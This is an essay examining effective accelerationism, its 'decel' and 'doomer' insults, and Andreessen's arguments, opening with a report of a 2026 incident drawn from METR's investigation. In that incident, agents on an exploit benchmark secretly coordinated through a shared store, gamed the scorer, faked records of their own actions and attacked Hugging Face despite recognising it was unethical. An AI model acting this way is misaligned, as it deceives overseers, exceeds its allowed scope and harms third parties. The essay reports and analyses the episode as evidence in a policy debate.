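An incident at OpenAI in July 2026, three years after the June essay, was a hard test of the toaster comparison. The company was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

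OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. That would have been enough to pass, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags.

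They spent the next few days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. They built easier versions of the programs they had to attack and tried to swap them in, and they found a way to fake entries in the records of their own actions. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. According to METR, the agents recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. At least one refused after reasoning that the activity was malicious. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted to know its name so that people could honour it.

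The agents pursued an aim for days, tried another route when one failed, and recruited help, which is goal-directed behaviour by any useful definition. A toaster does none of this, so comparing AI to one is unconvincing. Andreessen's assurance that people control AI is equally unconvincing.

He could fairly reply that people supplied the goal. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and METR doesn't describe any hatred of humans or wish to be free of them. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to an automated scorer. But a machine that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody wanted, even without hating anyone, is very close to what AI safety researchers have been warning about.

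The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, though Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%.

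The test may also have provoked the behaviour. A LessWrong commenter argued that the benchmark practically invites cheating, citing METR's estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. That would help explain why the agents cheated, but real employers also set impossible tasks.

None of this shows that AI is likely to cause human extinction, or that any of these agents had ambitions beyond their assignments. It also gives little support to Verdon and Bayeslord's argument. The agents were resourceful and cooperative, and nobody knows whether they were conscious or zombies. One responded to the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!", but a model trained on human writing could produce those words whether or not it felt anything.

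## “Decel” and “doomer”: the words used against AI safety

E/acc's followers have two insults for people who warn about agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A "doomer" thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe, and a "decel", short for "decelerationist", wants technology slowed or restricted. People often use the words interchangeably, but many of their targets fit only one. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone and that nobody can stop it is a doomer but not a decel. A union leader who wants to keep driverless lorries off the road for ten years is a decel, and may never have thought about extinction.

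### How the words spread

Verdon and Bayeslord used neither "decel" nor "doomer" in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022). They wrote of "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" and of "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people; EA is effective altruism). The second phrase is more careful than most of what came later, since it allows that other effective altruists might agree with them.

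"Doomer" was already internet slang for people who expected civilisation to collapse, for instance because the oil would run out. When Verdon spoke to Andreessen in March 2023, he used it to describe a mood he had been in himself. According to diyhpl.us, he said physicists can go down a "doomer rabbit hole" and become nihilists, because the universe may eventually run down and so nothing seems to have a point. Later that month, he applied the word to his opponents in a debate with Grimes, recorded in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023). He attacked "the EA or doomer mind virus", which he said had made some people depressed or suicidal, and recommended ridicule because he believed it calms frightened people.

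Andreessen stretches "doomer" further in the June essay, applying it to people who fear extinction, people who fear hate speech and misinformation, and "automation-kills-jobs doomers". The first two groups have often been at odds, and he himself says the first resents the second for changing the subject. He also wrongly says the second group brought in the term "AI alignment", which researchers worried about extinction were using years before ChatGPT.

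"Decel" is harder to date. The full word, "decelerationist", is older than e/acc. Its entry on wiki.neonvagabond.xyz, copied from Wiktionary, quotes a 2014 book about the Occupy protests that uses it for admirers of the economist E. F. Schumacher, who really did want a slower and more local economy. In the March debate Amjad Masad complained of a "deceleration mindset", but nobody seems to have said "decel". The short form appears in *Don't be a decel*, a post by the economist Noah Smith on Noahpinion. The post dates from the first week of October 2023, since it mentions that week's Nobel Prize for mRNA vaccines. Smith explains "decel" as existing e/acc slang, so it must be older than his post, but no e/acc post from 2022 that uses it seems to have surfaced.

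Andreessen published the manifesto about two weeks later. It doesn't use the word "decel", but it names "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" as an enemy and describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". A 404 Media reporter thought this sounded like e/acc's language and expected to be called a decel for objecting.

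By July 2024, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) had listed "decel", along with "slop" and "e/acc". It defines a decel as someone who thinks technology is moving dangerously fast and should be deliberately slowed. Smith had written that most decels wouldn't describe themselves that way, but that their attitudes "end up working in that direction". His definition is much broader, because it lets the speaker decide what effect other people's views have.

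### Baptists, Bootleggers and cults

Andreessen's June essay gives a serious argument behind the name-calling. He borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's idea that two kinds of people campaign for a restriction. When the United States banned alcohol, "Baptists" supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was ruining society, while "Bootleggers" profited from selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen thinks the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to rein in banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks grew much larger after it passed. He expects big AI companies to use other people's sincere fears to get rules that keep out competitors.

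Verdon and Masad had said much the same in March. Masad's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. He thought such caution had set open models back three years, and that the people behind it were either cynics or "useful idiots". Andreessen could have reached this view without e/acc, since Yandle had published the idea in 1983.

The worry is reasonable, because a licence that costs $10 million would be a nuisance for OpenAI but would put a startup out of business. One commenter in *What is up with e/acc*, a LessWrong discussion, has little sympathy for the movement but says its best argument is that AI is unlikely to go rogue, whereas the political left is likely to capture the industry through regulation. That argument makes sense only if the chance of a catastrophe is very low, because extinction is irreversible, while a later government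 can break up a cartel.

Andreessen weakens the idea of the Bootlegger by applying it to almost everyone who studies AI safety. He writes that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread panic is probably a Bootlegger. By that standard, fire inspectors would be suspect because they are paid to warn about fires. So would Andreessen, whose firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, as Mother Jones points out.

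Strictly speaking, investors who oppose regulation aren't Bootleggers, because a Bootlegger needs the ban. They are more like the brewers, who fought Prohibition because it would close their breweries. Most people now think the brewers were right, so a financial stake doesn't make the investors wrong, but their lobbying deserves the same suspicion as OpenAI's. Andreessen's firm was one of the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that spent heavily against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht argues that such spending works by creating "a climate of fear" in which politicians avoid AI regulation entirely. He thinks it may have backfired in this case, since the attacks brought Bores donations and support.

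The cult comparison is much weaker, because it fits both sides so easily that it doesn't help decide which is right. Andreessen writes that "AI risk" has become a cult and mentions Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, though he allows that many cults are harmless. He then takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. The same can be done with e/acc, where the transformation is the technocapital singularity and the devoted few who bring it about are the engineers. Verdon described them to Grimes as heroes sacrificing their lives for a greater good, and she warned him in the same conversation that he was in danger of creating an "e/acc death cult". That October Margaux MacColl published an article about the movement headlined "It's a Cult", and in September 2026 Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers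 and the Public Need to Know*, made the charge against the people who promote superintelligence to investors.

In the same passage, Andreessen asks a better question, which is what would prove the believers in AI risk wrong. They should have an answer. Some of their predictions can be tested, such as the prediction that capable agents will pursue a goal by breaking rules nobody expected them to break. They could reasonably cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence for that one. Andreessen should also say what would change his own mind.

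### Is slowing AI down murder?

Delay has victims, and they are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. If a drug that would save 10,000 people a year arrives a year late, 10,000 people die, and their families never learn that a faster process would have saved them. This is the strongest part of Andreessen's case. He lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could reduce, and writes that deaths which a prevented AI would have averted are "a form of murder". That conclusion needs four premises:

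1. AI will prevent deaths that nothing else would prevent as soon.
2. Slowing AI's development delays those benefits.
3. The delay doesn't save at least as many lives by making AI safer.
4. Blocking a rescue in this way is morally equivalent to murder.

The first is very plausible. The second is true to some extent, but new medicines also have to get through trials, factories and hospitals, so a six-month pause in training models would not necessarily delay cures by six months. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), Andreessen himself now thinks that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, because they forget the "messy reality of 8 billion people". If people are the bottleneck, delaying the technology causes fewer deaths than it otherwise would.

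A rough calculation helps assess the third premise. Suppose AI will eventually prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths that occur each year, and a pause delays this by six months. Then 3 million people would die whom AI would have saved. That is a terrible loss, and anyone who proposes a pause ought to face it. But about 8 billion people are alive, so the pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 2,700.

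Verdon thinks the chance is already close to zero, which would leave almost nothing to reduce. Andreessen could add that a pause might increase the danger by letting a less careful country catch up. Both objections are legitimate, but neither has anything to do with murder. They concern how risky AI is and whether a pause would help, which the two sides already disagreed about.

The fourth premise is the worst. Andreessen writes of AI that was "prevented from existing", which is narrower than saying that failing to save someone is the same as killing them. The broader claim would make a murderer of a venture capitalist who backed a video game company instead of a cancer startup. Stopping a rescuer is worse than failing to be one, and a man who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has done something close to killing. But if he does it because he wrongly believes a fallen cable has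 electrified the water, he has made a dreadful mistake, and it isn't murder, because he was trying to save lives.

Regulators who delay a product over safety concerns are sometimes right. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Andreessen describes blocking life-saving AI as a form of murder, but if the same description were applied to Kelsey's delay, nobody could have known whether it fit until the evidence on the drug came in.

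He also writes in the manifesto that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas. That is hard to reconcile with his reference to murder, since murder is something people do. Molly White, in Citation Needed, took him to mean that people who want guardrails are no better than murderers, and that reading is fair.

### Who counts as a decel

Bayeslord, a founder of the movement, supports much of what the words "decel" and "doomer" are supposed to condemn. He told Grimes that he favoured work on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and he praised Anthropic's interpretability research. The New Atlantis also quotes him as saying he wants "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". He objects to compulsion, and told Grimes that he opposed licences for using advanced chips and the idea of sabotaging chip factories.

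Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered the manifesto in November 2023 with a philosophy he called "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that make attacks easier. He takes the danger from AI seriously, but he shares e/acc's fear that the usual remedies would lead to something like a world government. That March, Grimes had made a similar suggestion to Verdon, which was to slow AI slightly and put the effort into improving human intelligence. Verdon liked the idea of improving human intelligence, but said the market should decide how much to bet on each technology. Markets do this poorly for protective technologies, because somebody who pays for clean air in a building also protects visitors who paid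 nothing.

Dario Amodei is the hardest person to classify. His company, Anthropic, has sped AI up as much as almost any other. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He is a decel by the dictionary's definition but may not be by Smith's, given everything else Anthropic has built and how little the delay was expected to matter. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Bayeslord has no reason to object under his stated principle, since nobody forced Anthropic to wait. But Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration" of AI causes deaths, which would include this one. The delay also fits poorly with the theory that AI companies preach caution to hurt their rivals, because it applied only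 to Anthropic.

Calling all these people decels hides what they disagree about. Verdon disagrees with Buterin about whether anyone should steer technology, and with Amodei about how dangerous it is. Advocates of degrowth doubt that rich countries should keep growing, a view few AI safety researchers hold. Yet in *Accelerate or Die!*, Lonsdale introduces e/acc as a response to "the degrowth and doomer movements", as though they were allies. Some people did try to keep the categories apart. In *E/acc rising*, written in late 2023, Santiago Cortés listed doomers, decels and "safetycels", who merely want safety to come first, though the last term never became as common as the other two.

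Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects that the word "decel" makes it "morally suspect" to question the movement, and calls this authoritarian. "Authoritarian" is too strong a word for an internet insult, but the insults did have an effect. Grimes, who called herself anti-doomer, told Verdon and Bayeslord about people at parties who apologised at length before saying that somebody should work on understanding how the models think. Bayeslord agreed that somebody should, which those people evidently didn't know.

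### A decel president

By April 2025 critics were applying "decel" to Donald Trump, whom Andreessen had backed in 2024. 404 Media accused Andreessen and his allies of having ended up with "a decel president". According to Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*, the complaint was about a brain drain and tariffs that hurt technology companies, not AI safety. This is Smith's sense of the word, in which only the effect matters. The same headline calls Elon Musk an effective accelerationist, although the November 2023 TechCrunch article that Cambridge Dictionary quotes as its example had counted him among the decels for signing the open letter that asked for a pause.

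The charge fitted better more than a year later, when Trump's government did restrict AI directly. In June 2026, Techdirt reports, it made Anthropic turn off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. Officials were also said to be furious that Meta wouldn't let them vet its models in advance. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) recalls how Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had explained their support for Trump two years before. Horowitz had compared regulating AI in advance to outlawing cars because someone might build one that does 500 miles an hour. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, heard only "crickets" from the two men about the new restrictions, and concluded that they had wanted access to power all along. Their silence is embarrassing, but it doesn't prove his conclusion, since investors often have reasons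 to avoid a public quarrel with the government.

Andreessen posted that month about a world with a single permitted AI, and Verdon and Martín Casado, a general partner at a16z, engaged with the post. A news aggregator presented it in a headline as his proposal. It reads much more like satire of people who want AI under central control, and taken literally, it describes the cartel he warned about in the June essay.

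By September, three months after switching off two of the most capable models in the world, the administration was using e/acc's vocabulary itself. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, described "Trump's war on AI doomers". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, then reported that the government was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week after *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, called the president's AI doctrine "accelerationist".
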